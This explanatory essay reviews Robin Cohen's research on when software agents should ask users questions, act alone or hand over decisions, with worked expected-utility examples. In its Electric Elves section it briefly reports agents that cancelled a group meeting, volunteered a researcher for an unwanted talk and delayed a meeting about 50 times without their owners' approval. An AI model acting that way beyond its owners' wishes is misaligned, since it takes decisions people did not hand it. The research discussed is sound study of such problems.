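# Robin Cohen on when AI agents should ask, act alone or hand decisions to people

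## What problem was Cohen trying to solve?

Robin Cohen is a computer scientist who has worked at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada, since 1984. The university's *Research Interests* page lists her fields as multiagent systems (groups of programs that act and interact), user modeling and intelligent interaction. Any software agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, must choose whether to ask the person a question, act by itself or hand the decision to someone else. From the late 1990s, Cohen and her students, notably Michael Fleming, Michael Cheng and Hyunggu Jung, built models of this choice.

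Cohen was trying to work out how a program could decide, case by case, whether asking its user a question was worth the trouble. An agent that never asks will make mistakes that a single question could have prevented, but if it asks about everything, it saves its user no work and the user will probably switch it off.

### Automation against control

Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about how much a program should do without being asked. Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, recalled a series of well-publicized debates between advocates of intelligent agents that would automate everything the user needed and advocates of graphical interfaces that left control and decisions with the user. Both approaches have their appeal, since filing e-mail by hand is tedious, but a program may put a message in the wrong folder, where its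 owner is unlikely to find it.

Hearst thought AI researchers and interface designers were working on halves of one problem. The researchers model how a person thinks so that a computer can act intelligently, while the designers draw on the intelligence the user already has. She suggested that "mixed-initiative interaction" might connect the two fields. Her example was AIDE, a system that helps a person explore a dataset with a statistics package. AIDE makes its own suggestions and also responds when the user tells it where to go next.

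In a mixed-initiative system, either the user or the program may take the lead in solving a problem or directing the interaction. By contrast, some programs take an input and return an output with no further exchange. The term goes back to at least 1970, when Carbonell used it for a teaching program that held a dialogue with students (Jiang and Arkin, 2015, *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*). By the late 1990s it covered much more than conversation. James Allen, who worked on planning systems at the University of Rochester, wanted each party to contribute what it does best and to negotiate its role as the work went along.

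In adjustable autonomy, a related idea, an agent can keep a decision or pass it to a person or another agent, depending on the situation. Cheng wrote his 2005 master's thesis on it under Cohen's supervision, according to her University of Waterloo faculty page. The idea overlaps with mixed initiative, but a program can show mixed initiative without any change in who decides, for example by repeatedly interrupting its user with questions while still making every final decision itself.

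Either kind of system needs a user model, which stores estimates of the user's knowledge, willingness to help, preferences and current state. Without one, a program can't distinguish a question the user could answer in a second from one that would confuse or annoy her.

### What counts as taking the initiative

If a system is supposed to share the initiative, its designer ought to know what initiative is. Nobody agreed on that. Cohen, Allaby and colleagues (1998), in *What is Initiative?*, a paper with twelve authors, found no real consensus in the field about what the word meant. They laid out several competing theories and tried to show what each could offer to someone designing a system. Jiang and Arkin quote three of the resulting definitions:

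- "control over the flow of conversation"
- "exercising of the power to perform a task for solving a problem"
- "seizing control of a conversation by presenting a goal to achieve"

A short dialogue shows that these three things are different, though they sound alike. Chu-Carroll and Brown (1997), in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, imagine two agents planning rail shipments. The first proposes sending a boxcar to Corning through Dansville. The second replies that they can't go through Dansville because one of their engines is already using that track.

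Who has the initiative after the reply depends on how initiative is defined. If it is control over the flow of conversation, the second speaker has it, since the talk has turned to the blocked track. If it means presenting a goal to achieve, the first speaker still has it, because getting the boxcar to Corning is the only goal anyone has put forward. Chu-Carroll and Brown built the example to support their own distinction. In their terms, the second speaker has taken over the "dialogue initiative", but the first speaker still has the "task initiative". If the second speaker had also suggested another route, she would have taken both.

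The choice of definition also affects what researchers measure. Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2021), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search*, treat initiative as control over the direction of the dialogue and compare more than 150,000 transcripts on that basis. They also describe an early study by Walker and Whittaker, who analysed 24 transcripts by hand. In advisory conversations such as financial consultations, the expert and the person seeking help shared control almost equally. In dialogues where the expert mostly gave instructions, the expert held control about 90% of the time. Those figures could look quite different if initiative were counted by who brings the goal, because the person with the problem usually brings it.

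An e-mail program can perform a task without starting a conversation, for example by silently filing a message. It can also take over the conversation but leave the task to the user, by opening a window and asking where the message should go. The agent that Fleming and Cohen designed in the same year could do either, and most of their design concerns when to do each.

### The MIT agents and their two thresholds

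In *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (1998), Fleming and Cohen describe the "learning interface agents" they started from, which the Software Agents group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built earlier in the decade. Each agent learned by watching the user and storing each situation together with what the user did in it. When a new situation came up, such as the arrival of a message, the agent computed its distance from each stored situation, picked the nearest ones, and chose an action based on what the user had done in them. It then assigned a confidence value to that action.

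The agent then compared its confidence with two thresholds that the user had set. If the confidence reached the "do-it" threshold, the agent performed the action and added it to a list that the user could review later. If it reached only the lower "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action instead. If it reached neither, the agent consulted other agents, if there were any, and applied the same two tests to their advice. If that failed too, it did nothing.

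This is already a simple form of adjustable autonomy, since the user decides how sure the agent must be before it acts alone. But Fleming and Cohen saw several faults in it. The agents handled ambiguous situations badly, communicated so little that users would find them hard to understand or trust, and could be slow because they might have to search a large store of old cases for each new one.

### What Fleming and Cohen added

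Their own agent keeps the two MIT thresholds and changes what happens around them. For each new situation it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for an explicit rule that covers the case. If it finds one, it applies the rule and stops. If it finds rules that conflict, it asks the user to sort out the conflict.
2. With no rule to apply, it scores the possible actions from past cases, much as the MIT agents did.
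3. If one action clearly wins, the agent computes its confidence and uses the do-it and tell-me thresholds as before. Fleming and Cohen suggest that a "clear" winner might be one whose score beats the next best by 10%. When the agent is confident enough to act, it also proposes a rule for the user to approve, edit or reject.
4. If two or more actions score about the same, it looks for trustworthy advice from other agents.
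5. If the choice is still unclear, it computes a "clarification factor" and compares it with a "bother threshold" that the user has set. Above the threshold, it opens a dialogue with the user straight away.

The clarification factor is a single number for how much a question is warranted. It depends on how close the competing scores are, how important the actions seem (judged by the do-it thresholds the user has set) and how often the agent has bothered the user lately. Fleming and Cohen don't give the formula in this short paper. The bother threshold lets users set how much interruption they will tolerate. The MIT design had no such setting.

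The agent puts any question that falls below the threshold in a small "question box" in the lower left corner of the screen, which shows how many questions are waiting. The user can click on it whenever it suits her. I think this is the cleverest part of the design, because the agent can leave a question for later instead of having to either interrupt her or keep quiet.

Fleming and Cohen also add rules, such as an instruction to delete any message with the subject "Make money fast". The MIT agents had what were called rules, but they stored each one as an imaginary past case and weighed it along with the real ones. The new design keeps rules in their own database and applies a matching rule immediately. This should usually save time, though Fleming and Cohen caution that the gain depends on the number of rules and how the system stores them. Users can also read the database, which is much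 easier than interpreting a table of learned weights.

### The hockey-pool message

Suppose the agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in the David folder and messages with the subject "Hockey pool" in the Hockey folder. Then David Fleming sends a message with the subject "Hockey pool".

The agent gives each field of a message a weight, according to how well that field has predicted the user's actions in the past. In the example the sender has a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88, the Cc line 0.08 and the date 0.01. To compare the new message with an old one, the agent takes the distance between them in each field, multiplies it by the field's weight and adds up the results. A distance of 0 means that the two values match. These are the four nearest past messages (the Cc distance is 0 for all of them):

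| Past message | Sender distance | Date distance | Subject distance | Overall distance | User's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Fleming, "Habs" | 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.8714 | Filed under David |
| David Fleming, "Hi" | 0 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.8892 | Filed under David |
| Owen Barnhill, "Hockey pool" | 1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.9086 | Filed under Hockey |
| S. Fillmore, "Hockey pool" | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.9090 | Filed under Hockey |

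For the "Habs" message, for instance, the sum is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.98 = 0.8714.

Filing under David scores 2.272 and filing under Hockey scores 2.201. Fleming and Cohen don't explain how they turn distances into scores, but adding the reciprocals of the distances reproduces both numbers: 1/0.8714 + 1/0.8892 is 2.272, and 1/0.9086 + 1/0.9090 is 2.201. The David folder is ahead by about 3%, well short of the 10% needed for a clear winner. Most of that lead comes from the slightly higher weight given to the sender than to the subject. The rest comes mainly from the "Habs" message, whose subject line counts as slightly less than a complete mismatch.

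Maxims, the MIT group's e-mail agent, would pick the David folder because it has the higher score, but with very low confidence. Fleming and Cohen argue that it would therefore probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice the unfiled message and file it herself.

The new agent considers asking the user because the two options' scores are nearly tied. If no other agent can settle the matter and the clarification factor exceeds the bother threshold, it opens a window that shows the message and both options with their scores. The window also gives a reason for each option in plain English: the user has filed 95% of past messages from David Fleming under David, and 100% of past messages about the hockey pool under Hockey. She clicks on the option she wants.

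Say she picks Hockey, the option with the lower score. The agent then proposes two rules, one only for hockey-pool messages from David Fleming and one for hockey-pool messages from anybody. She can accept or edit either rule, or cancel. Once she has accepted a rule, the agent will file the next such message without asking, which can make the interruption worthwhile.

However, the agent asks this question only when actions are tied. If one action is far ahead of the others, the agent doesn't compute a clarification factor, even if its confidence in that action is low. Fleming and Cohen do say that an agent with too little information to act can leave a message in the question box, so the user may still learn of such a case later.

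### What the design was for

Fleming and Cohen hoped that more interaction would improve the agent's performance and increase trust and understanding between agent and user. They also wanted the agent to check its predictions against what the user actually did, and to propose changes to the thresholds when its record warranted them. Otherwise the user would have the chore of monitoring the agent to decide how much freedom to give it. They thought the same approach would suit recommender systems, such as programs that suggest web pages, where users may have little reason to trust an unexplained recommendation.

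Fleming and Cohen describe a design and report no user trial. They compare it with Maxims by reasoning about what that program would do with one invented message. The paper contains no evidence that people would trust an agent more if it explained itself and asked sensible questions, though this is plausible.

The clarification factor, at least as the short paper describes it, also leaves out whether the user is likely to know the answer and how much harm waiting for one could do. This hardly matters for hockey-pool messages, since the user knows where she wants them and nothing bad happens if they sit in the inbox until the evening. It matters a lot when the user may not know the answer or a delay could do harm, and Fleming and Cohen went on to develop a rule for asking based on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and summed over all outcomes.

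## When should an agent interrupt its user with a question?

Between 2001 and 2004, Fleming and Cohen developed a more general rule than the clarification factor of their 1998 e-mail agent. The agent estimates how much a question would improve its decision and how serious the drawbacks of interrupting would be, and it asks only if the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The rule is not specific to e-mail, and *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 2001) takes its examples from sports scheduling. *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (Jung, 2010), a master's thesis that Cohen supervised, sets out the formulas.

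### Benefit and cost

The agent first computes the expected utility of each action it could take without asking, given what it already knows. The highest of these values is EU(not ask).

It then considers each answer the user might give. Each answer would make some action look best, so the agent takes the expected utility of that action and averages over the answers, giving the likelier ones more weight. The result is EU(with answer). But the user may not reply, or may say she doesn't know, and then the agent does what it would have done anyway. So:

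EU(ask) = P(response) × EU(with answer) + (1 − P(response)) × EU(not ask)

The benefit of asking is EU(ask) minus EU(not ask), which simplifies to:

Benefit = P(response) × (EU(with answer) − EU(not ask))

It follows that a question is worthless if every possible answer would leave the agent doing the same thing, however unsure the agent is.

The cost is a weighted sum of two parts:

Cost = time weight × time cost + bother weight × bother cost

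The weights put delay and annoyance on the same scale as the benefit. Jung notes that Fleming also briefly discussed the burden of carrying out the query itself, such as fetching information from a database.

### The fire brigade and the bridge

Jung describes an agent that must route a fire brigade to a fire after an earthquake. The direct route crosses a bridge that may have collapsed. If it has, the brigade will have to make a time-consuming detour. A longer route avoids the bridge. The agent can ask whether the bridge is usable.

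The scenario has no numbers, so here are some invented ones. The bridge is sound with probability 0.6. The bridge route is worth 100 if the bridge is sound and 20 if it isn't, and the longer route is worth 60 either way. The user will answer with probability 0.75, and any answer she gives will be correct.

1. Without asking, the bridge route has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. That beats 60, so the agent would send the brigade over the bridge, and EU(not ask) is 68.
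2. With an answer, the agent would choose the bridge if it is sound and the longer route if it isn't. EU(with answer) is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84.
3. Since the user may not answer, EU(ask) is 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 68 = 80.
4. The benefit of asking is 80 − 68 = 12.

All of the benefit comes from cases where the bridge is down and the answer saves the brigade a wasted trip. If the agent put the chance of a sound bridge at 0.9, the benefit would be only 3, so an overconfident agent will ask too rarely. If the user's answers were right only nine times out of ten, the benefit would fall from 12 to 9. If the longer route were worth less than 20, asking would be pointless, because the brigade should try the bridge whatever the user says.

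Fleming and Cohen meant the rule for what they called "single decision" problems, in which the agent decides whether to ask, then picks an action and carries it out to complete the task. It can't plan a series of questions or turn to a second person when the first doesn't reply. The rule also ignores later benefits unless the designer builds them into the utilities. In the hockey-pool example, one such benefit was that the user's answer led to a filing rule that would spare her the same question in future. *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, by Cohen, Jung and colleagues, begins with this setting of one agent and one user and then expands it to several agents.

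### How much does a question bother someone?

Fleming built his bother cost on two principles, which Jung reports. Recent interruptions and difficult questions should count for more than old interruptions and easy questions, and the user's willingness to interact is critical. The system first computes the bother so far, or BSF:

BSF = the sum, over all interactions, of c × β^t

Here c is how bothersome an interaction was (for instance, how much mental effort it took), t is the time since it happened, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the effect of old interruptions. The sum includes the question the agent is considering asking now. Suppose β is 0.5 per hour, the new question scores 3, and a question the agent asked an hour ago scored 4. The bother so far is then 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5.

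The bother cost is:

Bother cost = (10 − w) + (1 − α^BSF) / (1 − α), where α = 1.26 − 0.05w

The user's willingness, w, runs from 0 to 10. The first term is the burden of disturbing her at all, and the second grows as interruptions accumulate.

In the fire brigade example, asking has a benefit of 12. The BSF is 5, there is no time cost and the bother weight is 1. For a willing user with w = 8, α is 0.86 and the bother cost is 2 + 3.8, or about 5.8, so the agent asks. For a reluctant user with w = 2, α is 1.16 and the bother cost is 8 + 6.9, or about 14.9, so it doesn't ask. The agent asks only if w is above about 3.8.

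Ignoring time is unrealistic when a building is on fire. If the penalty for delay were more than about 6.2, the agent would not ask even the willing user.

The gap between users widens quickly as the bother so far increases:

| Bother so far | Cost for w = 8 | Cost for w = 5 | Cost for w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 27.0 | 123.4 |

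Fleming chose the constants to produce curves like these. Jung describes the growth as "exponential-like" for unwilling users and "log-like" for willing ones, but a logarithm rises without limit, while the cost for a willing user levels off. With w = 8, the cost never exceeds about 9.1, so an agent that expects a benefit of 12 will ask the user no matter how often it has interrupted her. Even a very patient user would presumably be fed up by the fiftieth question. A designer could fix this by lowering w as the number of questions grows. Cheng's later version of the formula has no such ceiling.

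### Will she know the answer?

The 0.75 probability that the user answers was also invented, and a real system would have to estimate it. In their 2001 paper, Fleming and Cohen based the decision on a model of whether the user has the knowledge the system needs, is willing to provide it, and could understand the request.

A person may meet some of these conditions but not others. A police officer at the bridge may know how badly it is damaged but be too busy to reply, while a dispatcher across town may be willing to help but not know. A passer-by may have seen the damage but not understand a question about load ratings. If the three conditions were independent, the chance of a useful answer would be the product of their probabilities, which is only about 0.73 when each is 0.9.

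Fleming and Cohen presented this as a new use for user models. The system would use its model of a person to decide whether to interact with them at all, as well as to adapt its wording to them.

Willingness now affects both sides of the comparison. An unwilling user is less likely to answer, which lowers the benefit of asking, and she also has a higher bother cost. Both effects are real, so this needn't be double counting, but a wrong estimate of her willingness will distort both the benefit and the bother cost.

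A new system has hardly any record of its users, so its probabilities would be little better than guesses. The 2001 paper includes a qualitative version of the model for applications with sparse data. Fleming's *The use of increasingly specific user models* (2004) describes a way to start with rough numbers and improve them. The system keeps a table of probabilities with a row for each known user, each stereotype (a group of similar users) and all users together. Its columns are individual questions, classes of questions and the whole domain. The system estimates whether someone can answer a question by taking a weighted average of the relevant entries.

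His example user belongs mostly to the first stereotype (0.9) and slightly to the third (0.1). Since the system has no experience with her, it gives her own row no weight, the stereotypes 0.8 and the row for all users 0.2. The three rows that count therefore have weights of 0.72, 0.08 and 0.2. The question falls into the second class. Fleming's example has no numerical weights for the columns, so suppose the class of question gets 0.8 and the whole domain 0.2:

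| Row | This class of question | Whole domain | Average (0.8 and 0.2) | Weight of row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stereotype | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Third stereotype | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| All users | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The estimate is 0.72 × 0.52 + 0.08 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.60, or about 0.55.

As the system gains experience with the user, it gives her own row more weight, until that row far outweighs the others. In the example, her row has 0.3 for this class of question and 0.6 for the domain, so with the same column weights the estimate drops to 0.36, which suggests she knows less about such matters than people like her usually do. But her entry for this particular question is 0.7, so the estimate would rise again if the system eventually relied on that entry alone.

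These shifts can change the decision. Replacing 0.75 with 0.36 in the fire-brigade example lowers the benefit from 12 to about 5.8, which makes asking even the willing user only about as good as not asking.

The designer controls how fast the weights change. If they change too fast, the system will give up on a user after a couple of unanswered questions, and if they change too slowly, it will keep asking someone who never knows the answer. The system calculates the probabilities from how often it has asked a user each question and how often she has answered. These counts don't show whether her answers were right, or distinguish a user who ignores a question because she is busy from one who doesn't know the answer.

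### Horvitz's thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz also used expected utility to decide when a program should ask. His program at Microsoft Research, LookOut, examined each e-mail message as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. It could then fill in an appointment, ask her whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

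Horvitz gave each combination of the program's choice and the user's wishes a utility between 0 and 1. These values are invented:

| LookOut's choice | She wants an appointment | She doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, the expected utility is p for acting, 0.8 for asking and 1 − 0.8p for doing nothing. LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8.

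Now suppose she is concentrating on something else, so a question is worth only 0.6, and the other figures stay the same. The range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.6. If the value of asking falls below about 0.56, LookOut should never ask.

LookOut only has to compare p with two thresholds, much as the MIT agents compared their confidence with the "do-it" and "tell-me" settings. Users could set the thresholds directly or specify the utilities and let the program calculate the thresholds. Horvitz points out that thresholds set by hand still imply an expected-utility model. Someone who tells a program to act only when it is 95% sure implies how bad she thinks a mistake would be.

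LookOut differs from Fleming and Cohen's rule mainly in what the agent doesn't know. LookOut is unsure what the user wants, which she can nearly always tell it. An agent that asks about a bridge needs a fact about the world that the user may not have, so Fleming and Cohen's rule includes an estimate of whether she knows it. Their rule also keeps a running tally of past interruptions. Horvitz lets the utilities vary with the user's attention, but his paper has no formula for how interruptions add up.

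Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling service. They took longer over longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading.

Horvitz's twelve design principles also include doing less when unsure, as an alternative to asking. If LookOut can't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the most likely week and lets the user fill in the rest. In Fleming and Cohen's terms, a cautious action like this raises EU(not ask), which reduces the benefit of a question. Designers should probably look for such actions before deciding when to interrupt.

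### Where do the bother numbers come from?

The results of Fleming and Cohen's rule depend on numbers that nobody measured. In the fire-brigade example, the agent asks the willing user but not the reluctant one when the bother weight is 1. At 2.1 it asks neither, and at 0.8 it asks both. A designer can't use the formula to choose among these weights, and Fleming picked 1.26 and 0.05 for the shape of the curves.

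In *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* (2008), Hui, Gustafson and colleagues argued that designers of intelligent assistants should model these costs explicitly and base them on experiments where they can. They ran two experiments, each with 12 computer science graduate students who volunteered.

In the first experiment, participants typed a highlighted letter, ignored or dismissed a pop-up box, and typed a second letter. The researchers tested 480 configurations of the box's size, opacity, direction and distance from the target. The time participants took depended most on whether the box covered the target and, if it did, how opaque it was. Time rose linearly with opacity for half of the participants, while a cubic curve fitted best for the other half.

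The second experiment tested how much unused menu items slow selection. Participants had to find items in menus that showed 18, 62, 107 or 152 entries, of which they used only 15. For most participants, selection time depended linearly on the number of unused items, but one participant's times required a quadratic formula and another's a cubic one.

These experiments show that researchers can measure some of the burden an interface puts on its users, and that even the form of the equation can differ from person to person. Fleming's formula uses different constants for different users but has the same form for everyone. However, Hui and colleagues measured time, not annoyance, and users didn't have to answer anything in the pop-up box. A designer can't use their results to decide whether Fleming's 5.8 should have been 3 or 30.

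Hui and colleagues also had to work out from measured times what each user would prefer. To do this, they added traits such as how easily a user gets distracted or frustrated, and assumed in their simulation that the system knew them. The simulated menus adapted sensibly to different types of user, but they said usability studies were still needed to confirm this.

Jung partly defends the Waterloo models by citing experiments by Bailey and colleagues, which confirmed that how interruptible people are depends on their mental load at the time. The experiments support including the user's current state in the model, but they don't provide the parameter values. Jung treats setting those values as an open problem and suggests using sensors, machine learning and, ultimately, a thorough user study with medical professionals.

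One suggested starting point is Kapoor and Horvitz's work on experience sampling, in which a program occasionally questions people to build a predictive model of them. Finding out how much someone minds interruptions may require interrupting them, so the program has to weigh the value of better predictions against the disruption caused by extra questions.

Rough estimates are often good enough. If the benefit of asking about the bridge were 50, the agent would ask both users even if their bother costs were double the formula's estimates. If the benefit were 12, doubling the willing user's bother cost would raise it to 11.6, and the agent would still ask her, but by a margin of only 0.4.

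## Whom should an agent ask, and when should it hand over the decision?

Fleming and Cohen's rule covers one agent, one user and one question. In an office or a hospital, an agent can usually turn to several people, and some of them would decide better than it would. Cheng and Jung extended the rule to such settings. They built on a project at the University of Southern California whose first agents were bad at handing over decisions.

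### The Electric Elves

In the Electric Elves project, each member of a research group had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its owner to give talks. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) explains that Friday at first learned from its owner's past answers when to act alone and when to hand over a decision. Once it had handed one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while the owner's colleagues waited in the meeting room. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself if the owner hadn't replied within five minutes.

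That caused new problems. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its owner hadn't replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Scerri and colleagues blamed "one-shot" handovers, in which the agent either hands over a decision and waits or makes it alone. They replaced these with transfer-of-control strategies, which specify whom to approach, in what order, how long to wait and what to do if nobody answers. A strategy can also include steps that allow more time for an answer, such as delaying a meeting once by 15 minutes instead of repeatedly by five.

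To compare strategies, the agent considers each moment when someone might reply. It takes the expected quality of that person's decision, subtracts the harm to the team from waiting that long, and weights the result by the probability of a reply at that moment. The sum over all moments is the strategy's expected utility. Agents that planned this way ran around the clock for several months and made many thousands of decisions about who should decide. Some users still wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would come to them, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions.

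Jung gives an example of a strategy: Bob(5) Ed(10) Agent. Ed was going to present at a group meeting but has to cancel, and the agent must find a new time. It asks Bob, the team leader, to choose one and waits 5 time units. If Bob doesn't answer, it asks Ed and waits another 10. If Ed doesn't answer either, the agent chooses the time itself. (Elsewhere Jung treats such numbers as clock times, in which case Ed would have only from time 5 to time 10.)

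### Adding questions to handovers

The Electric Elves could hand a decision to a person or make it themselves, but they couldn't ask a person for information and then decide. In *Reasoning About Interaction in a Multi-user System*, Cheng and Cohen (2005) argue that this option matters most when the user isn't equipped to make the decision and the agent doesn't know enough to make it well.

The hybrid model that Cohen and colleagues developed in 2005 and 2006 lets an agent transfer control partially, by asking someone a question while keeping responsibility for what happens next, or fully, by handing over the decision. A strategy can mix the two, and it branches like a tree because the next step depends on the last answer.

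In the hybrid version of the meeting example, the agent asks Bob what matters most in choosing the new time. If Bob wants the meeting as early as possible, the agent can find a slot by itself. If he wants a time that suits the presenter, Ed is the better judge, so the agent hands Ed the decision and waits. If Bob doesn't reply or doesn't know, or if Ed doesn't reply, the agent does the best it can.

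Each path through the tree finishes at an end point where somebody decides. The expected utility of a strategy is:

EU(strategy) = the sum, over all end points, of probability × (decision quality − waiting cost − bother cost)

The bother cost at an end point includes everyone the agent has approached on the way there. The example has no numbers, so these are invented:

| End point | Probability | Decision quality | Waiting cost | Bother cost | Contribution |
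|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob wants it early, agent decides | 0.3 | 80 | 5 | 5 | 21.0 |
| Bob wants it to suit the presenter, Ed decides | 0.3 | 95 | 10 | 15 | 21.0 |
| Bob wants it to suit the presenter, Ed is silent, agent decides | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Bob is silent or has no idea, agent decides | 0.3 | 50 | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |

The total is 56.5. If the agent decided at once, with no waiting or bother, it would get 50, so it should ask Bob.

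But if the agent couldn't turn to Ed afterwards, it would have to guess when Bob wanted a time to suit the presenter. That branch would contribute 0.4 × (50 − 5 − 5) = 16 instead of 23.5, the total would drop to 49, and the question would no longer be worth asking. So the agent has to plan the later steps before it can tell whether the first one is worthwhile.

Planning ahead takes computing time because the number of possible trees grows quickly, so Cheng and Cohen limit the number of questions in a strategy. They expect a small limit to be enough in most settings, since the delay and bother of further questions will eventually outweigh their benefit.

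### How long should the agent wait?

Cheng and Cohen give their own numerical example. Bob tells his shopping agent to buy him a ticket to "a football movie". The agent estimates a 40% chance that he means American football and a 60% chance that he means soccer. One film is worth 100 to him if he means American football and nothing if he means soccer. The other is worth 30 if he means American football and 80 if he means soccer.

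If the agent doesn't ask, it should choose the second film, which has an expected utility of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 80 = 60. If it knew what Bob meant, its expected utility would be 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = 88. It can ask Bob, who takes 2.5 time units to reply on average, or another user, Oscar, who takes 2 but has only a 70% chance of knowing what Bob meant. Asking either user reduces utility by 5 for bothering them, and waiting until time t reduces it by t^1.5.

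The agent's best plan is to ask Bob and give up after 3.47 time units. This plan has an expected utility of 69.6, compared with at most 65.1 for asking Oscar. The agent should ask Oscar instead if his chance of knowing the answer were 95%. If the bother cost were 20, it should ask neither.

As a simplification, the formula behind these figures counts the whole waiting period against the agent even if Bob replies at once. Cheng and Cohen acknowledge that this gives a conservative estimate of a strategy's utility, but say the model can still be used to choose between strategies.

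In their example, though, counting only the time the agent actually spends waiting drastically changes how long it should wait. Asking Bob is then worth about 77.7, and the agent should be prepared to wait about 56 time units, by which point he will almost certainly have replied. The example assumes that Bob is as likely to reply in the next time unit as he was in the first, however long he has been silent, so the agent has little reason to give up on him early. The moment-by-moment calculation in the Electric Elves doesn't have this problem.

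### Sharing one person's patience

Cheng also changed Fleming's bother cost. In his version, which Jung sets out, the initial cost of approaching someone is:

Initial bother cost = unwillingness × attention state × difficulty

| Factor | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | 0.5 (willing) | 1 | 2 (unwilling) |
| Attention state | 0.75 (relaxed) | 1 | 1.25 (busy) |
| Difficulty | 5 (easy) | 10 | 20 (hard) |

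The cost ranges from 1.875 (0.5 × 0.75 × 5), when a willing, relaxed person gets an easy request, to 50 (2 × 1.25 × 20), when an unwilling, busy person gets a hard one.

With these values, a person's willingness matters much more than how busy she is. A request of medium difficulty places a burden of 15 on someone who is unwilling but relaxed, and only 6.25 on someone who is willing but busy. The difficulty factor also favours questions over handovers, since stating a preference is usually easier than making a whole decision.

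The agent then adds a penalty for how much it has already bothered the person. It scores each past request by difficulty, discounts the score by 10% per time unit, and adds up the results. It raises this total to the power of 0.75 for willing people, 1 for neutral ones and 1.25 for unwilling ones. A total of 20 gives a penalty of about 9.5 for a willing person and 42.3 for an unwilling one.

An agent can calculate this only if it knows about all of those requests. Suppose three agents share a user and each has just asked her a question of difficulty 10. Each agent knows only about its own question, so it puts the bother so far at 10 instead of 30. If she is unwilling, the charge should be about 70, but each agent calculates about 18. All three may keep asking her questions because each underestimates how much she has already been bothered.

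Cheng's solution is to give each user a proxy agent that handles all requests for that user's help. An agent that wants help sends the proxy its request, along with its estimate of the user's current bother cost. If the estimate is badly out of date, the proxy replies with a better one, and the agent can recalculate its strategy and perhaps ask someone else.

Correcting the agents' estimates takes time and extra messages. The proxy could instead keep every estimate current by telling all the agents about every interruption, but with ten agents, each interruption would lead to nine more messages. Correcting only large errors avoids most of these messages, though some agents will then work with slightly outdated estimates. The right error tolerance presumably depends on how much harm a late decision does.

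### The emergency room

In 2010 Jung adapted the hybrid model to hospital emergency rooms, where delay is dangerous and doctors' availability changes from minute to minute. The program advises the first clinical assistant, who has to find a doctor for each patient.

In Jung's model, the assistant asks only whether the doctor can take over. *Reasoning about Interaction for Hospital Decision Making* (Jung, 2010) states this as the difference from Cheng's original model. If the doctor agrees, the assistant transfers full control to her. If she doesn't reply, it tries the next doctor in the chain. If she refuses, or if no one in the chain replies, it makes a new plan with up-to-date information, since a doctor who was busy ten minutes ago may be free by then.

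The model also accounts for a doctor's expertise, based on how many similar patients they have treated. It treats busy doctors and less expert ones as less willing, so busyness raises the initial bother cost twice, through the attention state and through unwillingness.

Each patient has a criticality score that rises by 2%, 5% or 10% per time unit while the patient waits, fastest for the most critical patients. For a highly critical patient, the model raises the decision quality of the most expert doctors by 10% and lowers that of the least expert by 10%. For a patient with low criticality, it treats all doctors as equally good.

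One example concerns a highly critical heart patient and four doctors, e1 to e4:

| Doctor | Heart patients treated | State | Decision quality | Chance of agreeing | Initial bother cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 7 | Relaxed | 150 | 50% | 8.4 |
| e2 | 100 | Relaxed | 165 | 60% | 5.6 |
| e3 | 0 | Busy | 135 | 20% | 28.1 |
| e4 | 0 | Relaxed | 135 | 40% | 11.3 |

The program scores all 24 orders in which the assistant could ask the four doctors. The best is e2-e1-e4-e3, with an expected utility of 130.1. If e2 becomes busy, her chance of agreeing falls to 40% and her initial bother cost rises to 18.75. The best order is then e1-e2-e4-e3, with an expected utility of 110.0, so the assistant should ask e1, who has treated 7 heart patients, before e2, who has treated 100.

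The margin is small, because the best chain that still starts with e2 scores 108.6. If the bonus for expertise were 12% instead of 10%, e2 would come first again. Jung chose these percentages by hand, so the example shows that the model can trade expertise against bother, but not which doctor a real hospital should call.

In another example, the heart patient has low criticality and only e4 is relaxed. The program recommends asking e4 first, although she has treated 120 neurological patients and only two heart patients.

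### What is a refusal worth?

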